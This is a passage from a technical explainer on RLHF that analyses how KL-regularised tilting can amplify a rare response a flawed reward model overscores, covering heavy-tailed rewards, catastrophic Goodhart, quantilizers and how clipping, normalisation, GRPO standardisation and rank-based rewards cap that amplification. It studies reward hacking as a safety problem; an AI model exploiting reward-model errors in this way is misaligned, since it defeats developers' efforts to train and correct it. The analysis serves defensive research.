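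Kwa and colleagues also proved that, for heavy-tailed rewards, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Their construction raises the probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. As t increases, the KL divergence shrinks to zero, while the average reward still rises by at least about c.

Suppose the reference policy produces a reward above t with probability 1/t², and a new policy raises that probability to 10/t. At t = 10,000, the probability rises from one in 100 million to one in a thousand, which increases the average reward by about 20 at a KL divergence of only 0.01. At t = one million, the average increases by the same amount, and the divergence is 0.00015. With an exponential tail, exp(−t), raising the probability to 10/t at t = 10,000 increases the average by about 10, but the divergence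 is also about 10, and increasing t further does not reduce it.

The group of amplified responses becomes 100,000 times as likely in the first case and ten million times as likely in the second. Total KL falls from the first case to the second while the amplification ratio rises, so a developer who monitors only KL would judge the more extreme policy safer.

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in the true quality of the responses. They treat the reward as true utility plus an error, and they call it "catastrophic Goodhart" when a policy earns a huge reward through the error alone and is no better than the reference model. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Heavy-tailed errors make such policies possible. If error and utility are instead both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal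 policy's utility grows without limit as β falls. They concede that independence probably fails in practice, that these low-KL policies are only one family of high-reward policies, and that training may not find them.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α:

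D_α(π‖π_ref) = (1/(α − 1)) · log Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]^α

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. As α grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest amplification ratio, so an amplification cap is a limit on the Rényi divergence of infinite order. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios. A KL limit of 1 allows the harmful reply to reach a probability of 9.5%, whereas the same limit on the divergence of order 2 keeps it to 0.13%. A Rényi limit provably keeps the average reward under control for a broad class of heavy tails where a KL limit fails. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token-level attacks on a reward model, limiting higher-order divergences kept the reward in closer agreement with a separate "gold" reward than limiting KL did.

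### Measuring the upper tail

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues made an early attempt to test whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and the results were ambiguous. One diagnostic plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, while another test was consistent with a light one. They then scored 16,000 sequences that the chatbot Llama 7B-chat had generated from random openings. These scores were roughly normal with a slight skew to the left, and the team concluded that the tail was probably light.

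Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring text directly, using the reward model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace over 1,000 rounds. The best text scored 2.24, compared with a mean of 0.33 for the chatbot. Its log probability was about −1,340, which is a probability of about one in 10⁵⁸². A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and would raise the average score by only about 0.02.

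A lead of 1.9 at β = 0.1 multiplies a text's probability by at most 190 million, which makes no practical difference to nonsense text with probability 10⁻⁵⁸². That limit is much less reassuring for a fluent reply with probability one in a million. Even if 2.24 were the highest possible score, the cap based on the mean would still be 190 million, far above the trivial cap of one million that follows from probabilities not exceeding 1.

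The highest possible score is also unknown and may exceed 2.24. A sample or search shows only that the maximum is at least as high as the best score it finds, whereas an upper limit would have to hold for every untried text. After sampling n responses from the reference policy, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that responses scoring above the sample's highest have a total probability of at most about 3/n under that policy. For 16,000 responses this is about 0.02%, which is enough for almost 190 outputs as rare as the harmful reply. A sample of that size has only a 1.6% chance of containing that reply, and it gives no information about how high the missing scores are. A gradient search can reach rarer texts, but it stops when its own small changes no longer raise the score, so a better search may find a higher one.

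In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limitation for *best-of-N* selection, which samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score. The outcome depends almost entirely on the top 1/N of the reference policy's responses. A group of faulty responses much rarer than 1/N therefore has almost no effect on tests with N samples, but it can determine the outcome when N is larger. The researchers conclude that testing on a finite pool of responses cannot certify how best-of-N behaves when N exceeds the pool's size.

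More recent measurements still find many roughly normal distributions. *BEACON* (2025) reports that Nemotron reward scores for a single prompt are often close to normal, with occasional very low outliers. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) sampled 5,000 completions for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined 8,192 responses for each of four prompts and found that all four distributions were skewed to the left, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. These results make a normal distribution a reasonable choice for the ordinary responses in the running example, but they don't establish a limit on the score of a one-in-a-million response.

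Very short responses are an exception, since a computer can score all of them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) did this for single-token responses. Unlike in the samples above, all the score distributions had a long right tail, with a few tokens scoring far above the rest. The range of scores also differed greatly between reward models, so the same β can mean mild optimisation with one model and extreme optimisation with another. Scoring every response gives the exact maximum for one-token responses, but a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already allows 16 billion two-token responses.

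These papers use "heavy tail" in different senses. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated tail shapes from 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and found everything from light to heavy. But they first normalised scores to lie between 0 and 1, which presupposes a maximum, and they call a tail heavy when many responses score close to that maximum. Such a tail limits the amplification of a single output, because many high-scoring responses make Z large. In their tail model, a larger index κ means a heavier tail. At β = 0.1, a response with the maximum score has an amplification ratio of about 5,100 if κ = 0.1, but only 10 if κ = 1. Heavy tails in the sense of Kwa and colleagues have the opposite implication.

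The shape of the tail also doesn't show which responses are in it. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem and language model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so wrong answers could outnumber correct ones among the highest-scoring responses.

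A similar reversal can happen under tilting. Suppose both groups have normal scores, correct answers average 1 point higher, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.2 for wrong ones. Tilting multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by

exp( −1/β + (1.2² − 1²)/(2β²) )

At β = 1 this factor is 0.46, so the tilt favours correct answers. Below β = 0.22 it favours wrong ones, and at β = 0.1 the factor is about 163,000. That last figure assumes the distribution stays normal beyond twelve standard deviations, which no sample could confirm. Still, the calculation shows that a reward model can improve a policy at one temperature and ruin it at a lower one, even if no single score is wildly wrong.

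Gui and colleagues found that such failures are uncommon in practice. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct more often than average. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With Starling-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. The spread of the top scores, which a developer can measure without knowing which answers are correct, predicted no better than chance where a limit on N would help.

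## Clipping and normalising scores

Raw scores have no useful maximum, but a developer can impose one by *clipping*, which means replacing every score above a chosen ceiling with the ceiling, and often every score below a floor with the floor. Many RLHF programs also *normalise* scores by shifting and rescaling them, for example to mean zero and standard deviation one. Only clipping limits amplification, though the two operations often appear in the same line of code.

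### Why a ceiling caps amplification

Suppose a fraction q of the reference policy's responses to a prompt score at or above the ceiling. After clipping, they all have the same reward, and no response has a higher one. Tilting gives equal rewards equal amplification ratios, so these responses share a ratio M, which is the highest ratio of all. Their total probability under the tilted policy is qM. Since a probability cannot exceed 1,

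ratio ≤ M ≤ 1/q

The temperature, the floor and the shape of the score distribution play no part in this proof. (The result is also the quantile cap from earlier, with the threshold at the highest reward.)

If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and the ceiling is two standard deviations above the mean, about 2.3% of reference responses reach it, so the cap is 1/0.0228, or 44. At β = 0.1 the exact maximum is exp(20)/Z, with Z about 14.3 million, which gives 34. The range bound is far looser. With a matching floor two standard deviations below the mean, R is 4 and the bound is exp(40), or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

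In the previous section, the harmful reply had almost all the probability when its raw score was 8 points above the mean. With this ceiling, its probability is about 3.4 in 100,000, and it cannot reach 5 in 100,000 at any temperature. The highest ratio gets closer to the cap as the temperature falls, rising from 4.8 at β = 1 to 34 at β = 0.1 and 43 at β = 0.01.

| Ceiling, in standard deviations above the mean | Fraction reaching it | Cap 1/q | Highest ratio at β = 0.1 | Limit on the harmful reply |
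|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 1.9 | 0.0002% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 6.3 | 5.4 | 0.0006% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44 | 34 | 0.0044% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 741 | 507 | 0.074% |

### Where to put the limits

The simplest ceiling is one fixed number for all prompts. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tries this by replacing each score r with min(r, 5.0). But a fixed ceiling can give a very different q on each prompt, because Bradley–Terry training lets the general level of scores vary between prompts. Suppose the ceiling is 2 and the standard deviation is 1 on every prompt. On a prompt with a mean score of −3, only about three reference responses in ten million reach the ceiling, so the cap is 3.5 million, which is too high to limit the harmful reply. On a prompt with a mean of 3, 84% of responses reach the ceiling, so no response can become more than 1.2 times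 as likely and training can barely improve the model there.

A ceiling for each prompt avoids this. The developer samples n reference responses and uses the k-th highest score as the ceiling. The true q is unknown, but if scores are continuously distributed, q has a known distribution, and the average of 1/q over many such samples is n/(k − 1). With the second-highest of 16 scores as the ceiling, the average cap is 16. Using the highest of 16 is riskier because the best sampled response occasionally scores so high that almost no other response reaches it, which makes the average of 1/q infinite. Even so, the cap for any one prompt is at most 312 with 95% confidence, which keeps the harmful reply's probability below 0.04%. With 1,000 samples and k = 50, the cap is at most about 26 with the same confidence.

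In some programs, the ceiling on scores moves during training. Fu and colleagues test a clipping rule that keeps scores within one standard deviation of a running mean. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) standardises scores and then clips them at ±δ, with δ = 0.3 in one run. If the mean and standard deviation came from the reference policy and stayed fixed, 38% of normally distributed scores would reach that ceiling, and tilting could multiply an output's probability by at most 2.6. But running statistics change with the policy, so the ceiling rises as scores improve.

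Suppose scores are clipped only from above, at one standard deviation above the current policy's mean, and each round of training reaches its tilted policy at β = 0.1 before the ceiling moves. If the reference scores are standard normal, the first four ceilings are 1.0, 1.9, 2.6 and 3.1. They cap the increase in a response's probability, relative to the reference policy, at factors of 6, 35, 190 and 950. In every round about 15% of the current policy's responses reach the new ceiling, so a developer who counted those responses instead of the reference policy's would compute a cap of about 7 each time. A ceiling based on a running average over all past batches would also rise, but more slowly. If the ceiling settles, the 1/q result applies to the final ceiling, with q calculated under the reference policy.

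The floor limits how far tilting can reduce a response's probability, and it does not affect the cap. This limit can be unwelcome when the reward model correctly gives a harmful reply a very low score. Suppose that score is −10 and the ceiling is 2. At β = 1, tilting makes the reply about 34,000 times less likely without a floor, but only 11 times less likely with a floor at −2. At β = 0.1, the reply has almost no chance of being produced, with or without the floor.

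Clipping should come after every other reward term has been added. If a developer clips the score and then adds a brevity bonus worth up to 0.2, the cap on how much tilting can raise an output's probability grows by a factor of exp(2), or 7.4, at β = 0.1. The KL penalty, however, should be subtracted after clipping, as in the recipe that Zheng and colleagues recommend.

Some programs clip the penalty itself, by limiting the log ratio inside it. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that this can leave a mismatch between the intended objective and the one in use, however much data the developer collects. For example, with the log ratio limited to 3 and β = 0.1, the penalty for a policy that always gives the harmful reply falls from 1.38 to 0.3. A policy that spreads its probability over many top-scoring responses gets the same penalty, as long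 as each response is at least 20 times as likely as before. The two policies then have the same objective value, and the 1/q cap no longer holds.

### What clipping costs

Tilting doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses whose scores are clipped to the ceiling. If one answer scores 2.1 and another scores 6, a ceiling of 2 gives both a score of 2, whether the higher score reflects real quality or an error in the reward model. In the example with normally distributed scores, at β = 0.1, clipping lowers the average raw score under the tilted policy from 10 to about 2.3. The limit on how far tilting can raise the harmful reply's probability also applies to a superb answer with a reference probability of one in a million.

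The reward also provides no training signal for choosing among responses at the ceiling, though it still favours them over responses below it. The tilted policy in the example produces ceiling responses 77% of the time. If a training program compares eight responses at a time, about 13% of its groups will consist entirely of ceiling responses, and only the KL penalty will act on those groups.

As the temperature falls to zero, the policy becomes the reference policy restricted to its top-scoring fraction q. AI safety researchers call this a *quantilizer*. The idea is Jessica Taylor's, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it as a safer alternative to full maximisation. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the same cap, stating that a q-quantilizer picks no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Carey trained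 quantilizers on human demonstrations in three simulated games with flawed rewards. They outperformed agents that maximised the flawed reward in all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations in only one, at q = 0.01.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is pessimistic about such methods in general, arguing that limiting optimisation everywhere also limits useful planning and execution. This objection applies more to a low ceiling than to a high one. Zheng and colleagues could not find the best threshold in a few trials, because higher rewards did not reliably mean better responses, so they advise a loose limit. But loosening the ceiling from two to three standard deviations raises the cap in the normal example from 44 to 741.

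### Clipped rewards in theory

Theorists clip rewards for reasons that have little to do with single outputs. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how well preference training serves a population of users who disagree. They measure this by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best attainable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. They find that distortion can grow exponentially with the steepness of the Bradley–Terry model, which is how strongly a difference in utility affects a user's choices.

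Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, analyse RLHF with clipped rewards and trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between two distributions: the one that produced the responses in the preference data, and the reference policy. If B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between them, distortion in a representative regime grows only as the steepness times B, up to logarithmic factors. With no mismatch it is proportional to the steepness, which is the best possible up to a constant. (They write β for the steepness, which is unrelated to the temperature β here.)

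This is good news about average usefulness, but an average barely reflects rare outputs, so it doesn't limit the harmful reply.

Huang and colleagues use a variant of direct preference optimisation, in which the policy's own probability ratios imply a reward for each response. Their guarantee requires the implied rewards of any two responses to differ by a bounded amount. Discarding every policy that breaks this condition would be difficult in practice, so they clip the difference inside the training loss. Beyond the clip, the loss is flat and stops pushing the gap wider. This is weaker than clipping a reward, because the loss covers only pairs in the training data and does not narrow a gap that is already too wide.

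### Shifting and rescaling

Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change the tilted policy. Subtracting the mean score therefore has no effect on it, whether the mean is taken over one prompt or the whole dataset.

Dividing the scores by their standard deviation s has the same effect as multiplying the temperature β by s. If raw scores have a standard deviation of 2, standardising them and training at β = 0.1 gives the same tilted policy as training on the raw scores at β = 0.2. Standardising does not cap the scores, so a score eight standard deviations above the mean remains that far above it. In the running example the standard deviation was already 1, so standardising changes nothing and the harmful reply still gets almost all the probability.

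Using a separate standard deviation for each prompt gives each prompt its own effective temperature. This can be risky when all the responses to a prompt are about equally good. If their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the effective temperature on the raw scores falls from 0.1 to 0.005, and differences that may be pure noise determine which responses the model gives.

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest observed score and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest. Every observed score then lies between 0 and 1, but the score of an unobserved response can fall outside that range. Suppose 1,000 reference responses have scores between −3.24 and 3.24, which is typical for a standard normal distribution. The harmful reply with a raw score of 8 then has a scaled reward of 1.73. At β = 0.1, it becomes about 65,000 times as likely, and its probability rises to 6.5%.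 A developer who believed that all rewards lay between 0 and 1 would have relied on the range bound and concluded that the reply could become at most 22,026 times as likely, with a probability of at most 2.2%.

Replacing scaled rewards above 1 with 1 fixes this by capping every reward at the highest observed score. The harmful reply's ratio then falls from 65,000 to about 46.

Fu and colleagues normalise scores using running extremes. Once training samples the harmful reply, its score becomes the new maximum and every other reward shrinks. The range bound then holds, and the tilted policy for the new scale makes the reply only about 830 times as likely. The increase is limited because the new scale weakens the optimisation as a whole, raising the effective temperature on raw scores from 0.65 to 1.12. If all prompts share the same extremes, one outlying score on one prompt weakens training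 on all of them.

The formula for the tilted policy requires each response to have a fixed reward. Normalising with statistics that depend on the policy in training, such as a running mean or standard deviation, breaks this requirement because the reward of the same text changes as the policy changes. A running mean is harmless as long as it shifts all responses to a prompt equally. A running standard deviation usually shrinks as the policy concentrates on responses with similar scores, which lowers the effective temperature and strengthens the optimisation after the policy has already moved away from the reference. The formula applies again only if the statistics settle, and it then uses their final values.

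The 1/q cap holds at every temperature, so it still applies if a developer clips raw scores at a fixed ceiling and then shifts and rescales them.

### Group standardisation in GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, standardises rewards within very small samples. For each prompt it samples G responses from the current policy and replaces each reward by an *advantage*:

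A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

No advantage can exceed √(G − 1). To see why, note that the G advantages sum to zero and their squares sum to G. If one of them is z, the others sum to −z, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their squares sum to at least z²/(G − 1). Hence z² + z²/(G − 1) ≤ G, which simplifies to z² ≤ G − 1. Equality holds when all the other rewards are the same. (The limit is slightly lower in programs that divide by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation.)

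With 16 responses, the limit on the advantage is 3.87. If the harmful reply has a raw score of 8 and the other 15 responses are typical standard normal ones, its advantage is about 3.5. Raising its score to 80 increases the advantage only to 3.87. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that in groups of two, the better response has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whatever their scores.

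The number √(G − 1) limits the push in one update and not the total, so it can't be treated as a highest reward from which to derive a cap. The harmful reply receives another push every time it appears in a group and beats the others. GRPO also keeps a feature of PPO, the older algorithm it adapts, that removes the incentive to raise a probability by more than a set factor in one update. If that factor is 1.2, 76 updates are enough to multiply a probability by a million. The balance between the advantages and the KL penalty ultimately limits amplification, and the advantages themselves depend on the policy.

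Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out this balance for rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let p be the current policy's probability of success. In a very large group, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so a success has advantage √((1 − p)/p) and a failure has −√(p/(1 − p)). If p is one in a million, a success has an advantage of about 1,000. The gap between the two advantages is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is at least 2.

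If each round of training reaches its exact optimum, the new policy is the reference policy tilted by these advantages. This multiplies the reference odds of success by exp(gap/β), which is at least exp(2/β), or about 485 million at β = 0.1. Mroueh proves that any success rate that further rounds of training leave unchanged is higher than the reference policy's, as long as the reference policy's rate is strictly between 0 and 1.

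Mroueh uses the ordinary KL penalty for this analysis, but Vojnovic and Yun show that the penalty in the original GRPO behaves like the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref‖π), once the policy has stopped changing. The resulting policy has an amplification ratio of 1/(1 − a/β), where a is the response's expected advantage minus the policy's average, so it is not an exponential tilt. With only two reward values and large groups, the better-scoring responses end up with a total probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), however rare they were at the start.

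Suppose a faulty checker passes the harmful reply and nothing else. At β = 0.1 the ideal results differ greatly:

| Training objective | Final probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|
| Rewards 0 and 1, ordinary KL penalty | 2.2% |
| Group-standardised rewards, ordinary KL penalty (Mroueh) | above 99.7% |
| GRPO with its own penalty, groups of two (Vojnovic and Yun) | 90% |
| GRPO with its own penalty, large groups (Vojnovic and Yun) | 99% |

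The range bound computed from raw rewards of 0 and 1 is wrong for GRPO. Vojnovic and Yun describe the standard deviation of the rewards as a multiplier on the penalty's weight, and for rewards of 0 and 1 that standard deviation is at most one half.

Real training raises success rates much less than the formula predicts. Mroueh trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems with G = 16 and β = 0.1. After one pass through the data, its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The formula predicts near-certain success even on a question that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts. Questions with an estimated initial success rate of zero hardly improved, as expected if training can only reinforce responses that it samples.

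One remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and to use the ordinary KL penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that this essentially restores the RLHF objective, except that the reward is multiplied by 1 − 1/G. With G = 16 responses per group, β = 0.1 then acts like 0.107, and for rewards between 0 and 1 the range bound is about 11,800.

Another remedy is to clip the raw scores at a fixed ceiling before standardising them. Responses at the ceiling then share the highest expected advantage. In both Mroueh's policies and those of Vojnovic and Yun, the amplification ratio rises with the advantage, so these responses also share the highest ratio and the 1/q argument still applies. For a pass/fail checker, q is the reference policy's pass rate. The drawback is a noisier signal near the ceiling. If 15 of 16 responses reach it and the last falls short by 0.01, that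 last response has an advantage of −3.87, the same as it would have with a much lower score.

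## Squashing scores or replacing them with ranks

Clipping treats all scores above a ceiling as equal. *Squashing* instead passes every score through a smooth increasing function with a finite upper limit, so a higher score still gets a higher reward, but by less and less. A *rank transform* keeps only the order of the scores. Both give the developer a known highest reward, which raw scores lack.

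The examples below use the same setting as before. Ordinary responses have normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, the reward model mistakenly scores the harmful reply 8 points above their mean, and β is 0.1. With raw scores, that reply receives nearly all the probability.

### The sigmoid of a lead over a reference response

Fu and colleagues propose the reward

sigmoid(score − score of a reference response)

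where the reference response comes from the model before reinforcement learning. They call the method Preference as Reward, because under the Bradley–Terry model this number is the probability that an annotator would prefer the new response to the reference response. They want a bounded reward because very large rewards make it hard for PPO's critic, the network that predicts future reward, to learn. They also want the reward to rise quickly at first and then level off, since they find high scores easier to exploit.

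The reward lies between 0 and 1, so the range bound is 22,026. The cap falls a long way if the reference score is the median for the prompt. Half of the reference policy's responses then earn at least 0.5, and the quantile cap is

exp((1 − 0.5)/0.1) / 0.5 = 2 · exp(5) ≈ 297

This holds for any distribution of scores. With normal scores, numerical integration gives Z ≈ 850, and the harmful reply becomes 26 times as likely.

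A single reference response drawn at random may score far from the median, and about 2% of the time it scores at least two standard deviations above the mean. If it scores exactly two above, most ordinary responses get rewards near the bottom of the scale, Z drops to about 21, and the harmful reply becomes about 1,000 times as likely. Fu and colleagues also describe a version that averages the reward over several reference responses, which makes this outcome much less likely.

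The sigmoid shrinks differences between scores at both ends of the scale. If the reference score is 0, raw scores of 5 and 8 become rewards of 0.9933 and 0.9997. Tilting then favours the higher-scoring response by only 7%, instead of by a factor of exp(30). This helps when the high score is an error, but the same shrinking does harm at the bottom of the scale. If the reward model correctly gives the harmful reply a score of −10, its reward is almost 0, and tilting makes the reply only about 850 times less likely.

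### The log-sigmoid of a centred score

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, take the logarithm of the same quantity:

log sigmoid(score − reference score)

This reward is never above 0 and has no lower limit. It falls about as fast as the raw score when the score is far below the reference, and it soon levels off when the score is above the reference.

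In the derivation, a response is good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference response, and the goal of training is the reference policy conditioned on the response being good. Tilting by the log-sigmoid at β = 1 gives exactly this policy, because the exponential cancels the logarithm and leaves the probability of being good as the weight. At β = 0.1 the weight is the tenth power of that probability, which is the chance that ten independent annotators would all prefer the response.

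The practical reason is diminishing returns. Suppose one response would beat the reference response 99% of the time and another 99.9%. If the reference response is already good, a person would see little difference between these two, and a learned reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably. Yet at β = 1, tilting by raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by 10, while the log-sigmoid multiplies them by only 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 10 billion and 1.1.

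The missing lower limit does not matter, because the quantile cap needs only a highest reward, which is 0 here. If the reference score is the median, at least half of the reference policy's responses have a sigmoid of at least ½, so

Z ≥ ½ · (½)^(1/β), and therefore ratio ≤ 2^(1 + 1/β)

With the median as the reference score, the cap at β = 0.1 is 2^(1/β)/0.5, or 2,048. For a single property such as helpfulness, Wang and colleagues recommend the 85th percentile as a default, so that the reward keeps rising until a response is clearly good. Only 15% of responses then have a sigmoid of at least ½, which raises the cap to 2^(1/β)/0.15, or 6,827. With normal scores, the harmful reply's actual ratio is 34 with the median and 276 with the 85th percentile. The ratio is larger because a higher reference score leaves more of the range nearly linear, so the tilt is closer to one with raw scores.

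These caps double each time 1/β rises by one, so weak KL penalties make them much looser. Wang and colleagues used weaker penalties with the transformed reward than with raw scores to reach the same KL divergence. Their weakest penalty for helpfulness corresponds to β of about 0.02, compared with 0.09 for raw scores. At β = 0.02 the median formula gives a cap of 2^51, far above the trivial cap of one million. Using a higher threshold in the quantile cap gives a much lower value. With normal scores and the median as the reference, counting only responses that score at least 2.7 (one in 290) gives a cap of about 7,500.

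Scores must be centred separately for each prompt because the average level of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary, and it affects the result of a curved function but not of a tilt by raw scores. If the reference score were fixed at 0, a prompt whose scores average −10 would lie on the linear part of the curve, where the harmful reply keeps almost all of its lead. For a prompt whose scores average 10, every reward would be close to 0 and training would change almost nothing.

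Wang and colleagues sample 64 responses per prompt, train models to predict the mean and standard deviation of each prompt's scores, and compute the percentile assuming the scores are normally distributed. Errors in this prediction change the cap. If the predicted 85th percentile is one point too high, only about 2% of responses exceed it, and the cap rises to 49,000.

The same group adds up log-sigmoid rewards for different properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If the judgements are independent, the sum is the log probability that a response is good on both. The sum also has an upper limit of 0, but the cap on the increase in probability now depends on the share of responses that beat both reference scores. That share can be small, because helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. If it is a tenth, the simple bound on Z is 0.1 · (¼)^10 and the cap is about 10 million, which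 is too high to constrain the harmful reply.

The log-sigmoid discards very little at the low end. With the median as the reference, it makes a harmful reply with a correct score of −10 about 10^42 times less likely, whereas the plain sigmoid makes it only 850 times less likely.

### The average chance of beating the reference policy

A reward can also be a preference probability averaged over many opponents:

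w(y) = average over reference responses y′ of the probability that y beats y′

This is a special case of the objective that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, in which a non-decreasing function Ψ transforms each preference probability q before averaging. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lists the two main choices of Ψ. The log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), is unbounded and gives direct preference optimisation if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Leaving q unchanged gives w, which lies between 0 and 1.

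Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse the unchanged version in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, where they write β for the inverse temperature. Its optimum is the reference policy tilted by w. They assume only that a response is equally likely to win or lose against itself and that the two probabilities in any comparison add up to one, so their analysis does not require the Bradley–Terry model.

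Those two facts determine the mean reward. If two responses both come from the reference policy, neither has an advantage on average, so the mean of w is exactly ½. By Jensen's inequality,

ratio ≤ exp((1 − ½)/β) = exp(1/(2β))

which is 148 at β = 0.1. The developer needs no samples to compute this cap, and it holds even if preferences run in circles. It is also nearly attainable. If annotators were indifferent among all ordinary responses but always preferred the harmful reply, that reply would become 148 times as likely. With normal scores and Bradley–Terry preferences the factor is about 35, because some ordinary responses also win most of their comparisons and raise Z.

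The reward in Preference as Reward approaches w as the number of reference responses grows. This lowers the cap from 297 to 148. The cap of 297 requires the reference score to be the median.

The cap of 148 requires opponents drawn from the reference policy. Chen and colleagues allow any distribution of opponents, such as responses from another model that annotators have compared. The cap rises to exp(8), or about 3,000, if the opponents are strong and the reference policy wins only 20% of the time, and falls to 7.4 if they are weak and it wins 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues also study repeated training, in which each new policy influences the next round's opponents and reference policy, and prove that some settings make the policy oscillate or collapse towards a few responses. The cap of 148 applies there only relative to each round's reference policy.

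Like the sigmoid, w compresses the differences between high scores. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, tilting favours a response with a score of 8 over one with a score of 5 by only 11%.

### Ranks

A developer can score a response by the fraction of reference responses that score no higher, instead of estimating how often people would prefer it. Matrenok and colleagues use this fraction, called the rank or quantile reward, in their method QRPO. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) points out that the rank is also a win rate, the average chance of winning when a judge always picks the response with the higher score.

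Suppose scores are continuous, so that no two responses tie. For every t between 0 and 1, a fraction t of the reference responses have a rank of at most t. The ranks are therefore uniformly distributed, whatever the prompt, the model or the shape of the scores, and Z is a simple integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

The highest rank is 1, so the largest ratio is

exp(1/β) / Z = (1/β) / (1 − exp(−1/β))

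At β = 0.1, Z is 2,203 and the cap is 10.0005. A response gains probability only if its rank exceeds β log Z, which is 0.77, so 23% of reference responses become more likely.

The cap is this small because a fixed share of the reference policy's responses must have high ranks. A tenth of them always rank above 0.9, and these compete with the harmful reply for probability however far its raw score exceeds theirs. The weight exp(t/β) falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time the rank t drops by β, so tilting moves most of the probability to roughly the top fraction β of responses.

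Halving the temperature therefore doubles the cap but squares the range bound. The harmful reply could reach a probability of 1% only if β fell to 0.0001. Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results with QRPO at β = 0.0003, where the cap is about 3,300 and the harmful reply could reach 0.33%. They consider such low values unsuitable for training a model on many tasks at once.

#### Functions of the rank

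A developer may want a differently shaped reward, such as the square or the logarithm of the rank. If f is the function, Z is the integral of exp(f(t)/β), which a computer can evaluate once for all prompts. Matrenok and colleagues work out what happens at low temperatures for any smooth increasing f with a finite value and a positive slope at t = 1. They first shift and rescale f so that f(1) = 0 and f′(1) = 1, adjusting β to match. Then

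Z = β + f″(1) · β² + smaller terms

The top weight is exp(0) = 1, so the cap is about 1/β, or about f′(1)/β in the original units. Only the slope near the top rank matters, because almost all of Z comes from there.

| Function of the rank t | Estimate f′(1)/β at β = 0.1 | Exact cap at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| √t | 5 | 5.6 |
| t | 10 | 10.0 |
| log t | 10 | 11 |
| t² | 20 | 18.9 |
| Inverse of the normal distribution function | no finite slope | none |

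If the slope at the top is zero, the cap grows even more slowly. For 1 − (1 − t)², the cap is about 1.13/√β, or 3.6 at β = 0.1.

Tilting by the log rank gives the ratio (1 + 1/β) · t^(1/β). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the ratio n · t^(n−1) for best-of-n selection. The two ratios are equal when n = 1 + 1/β, so tilting by the log rank at β = 0.1 gives the same policy as sampling 11 responses and keeping the one with the highest score. No output can become more than 11 times as likely, because it has only 11 chances to be sampled.

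Mapping ranks onto a normal curve, as in the last row of the table, makes the rewards normally distributed again, so they have no cap. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) applies this map within each group of sampled responses. In a group of 16, the highest value is 1.86, about half of what GRPO's standardisation allows. As with GRPO, this limits the push from a single group but not the total change.

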